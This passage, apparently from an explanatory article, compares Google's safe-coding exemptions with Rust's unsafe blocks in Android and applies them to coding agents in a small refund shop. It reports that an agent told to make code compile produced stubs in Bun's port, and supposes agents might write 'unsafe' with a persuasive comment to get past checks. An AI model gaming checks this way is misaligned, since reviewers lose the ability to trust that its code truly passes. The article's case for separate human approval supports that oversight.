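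Two flaws from 2026 in the same driver concern timing. OSV's *CVE-2026-43433* (2026) describes a driver that copied values into the receiving program's memory and then read them back. A receiver that had found a way to write to that memory could change the values in between. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43434* describes a driver that could use an area of memory after something else had replaced it at the same address. An attacker would need a second flaw to exploit either one. Rust's types prevent neither these flaws nor the similar case of the approval that lapses between the test and the payment.

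### What the records mean for coding agents

In both deployments, the programmers wanted the rules to work. Kern writes that safe coding protects well-meaning developers from accidents but gives no assurance against malicious ones. A determined programmer could defeat `TrustedSqlString` with a function that looks up each character of a customer's text in a table of one-character literals and joins the results. Every piece then comes from the source code, so the program compiles. Kern reports that this has not been a significant problem, because trusted developers are very unlikely to write something so obviously wrong. Wang and colleagues also rely on developers' good sense, along with code review, to keep out deliberate casts.

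Coding agents are harder to place. They are seldom hostile, but the stubs in Bun's port show that an agent under instructions to make code compile can produce things that a Google engineer would be embarrassed to submit. The low number of exceptions at Google is therefore a poor forecast of how many bypasses agents would attempt. The methods for catching bypasses carry over better, because they don't depend on who wrote the code:

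| Condition | Google's web code | Rust in Android |
|---|---|---|
| Few open hatches | Under 1% of files exempt | About 4% of lines inside `unsafe` |
| A named owner for exceptions | A security team approves each one | Extra scrutiny, but no central list reported |
| Automatic detection of new ones | The compiler rejects unlisted uses | The compiler rejects risky operations outside `unsafe` |

Automatic detection provides less protection in Android, where a programmer can satisfy the compiler by typing `unsafe`. Google's web teams also require approval from someone who is not trying to finish the same task. An agent can easily write the keyword and a persuasive comment, so a refund shop most needs to copy the separate approval. The shop can require that approval for Rust code too, since Kern notes that a simple text search before each merge is enough to enforce the list in a small repository.

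Wang and colleagues say this is easier in an organisation with mandatory code review, a single repository that the experts can read, designated owners for particular files, and one build system for everybody. A refund shop with one repository and one build server can arrange these more easily than Google could. If it has no security team, it has to name someone to approve exceptions and a deputy for when that person is away.
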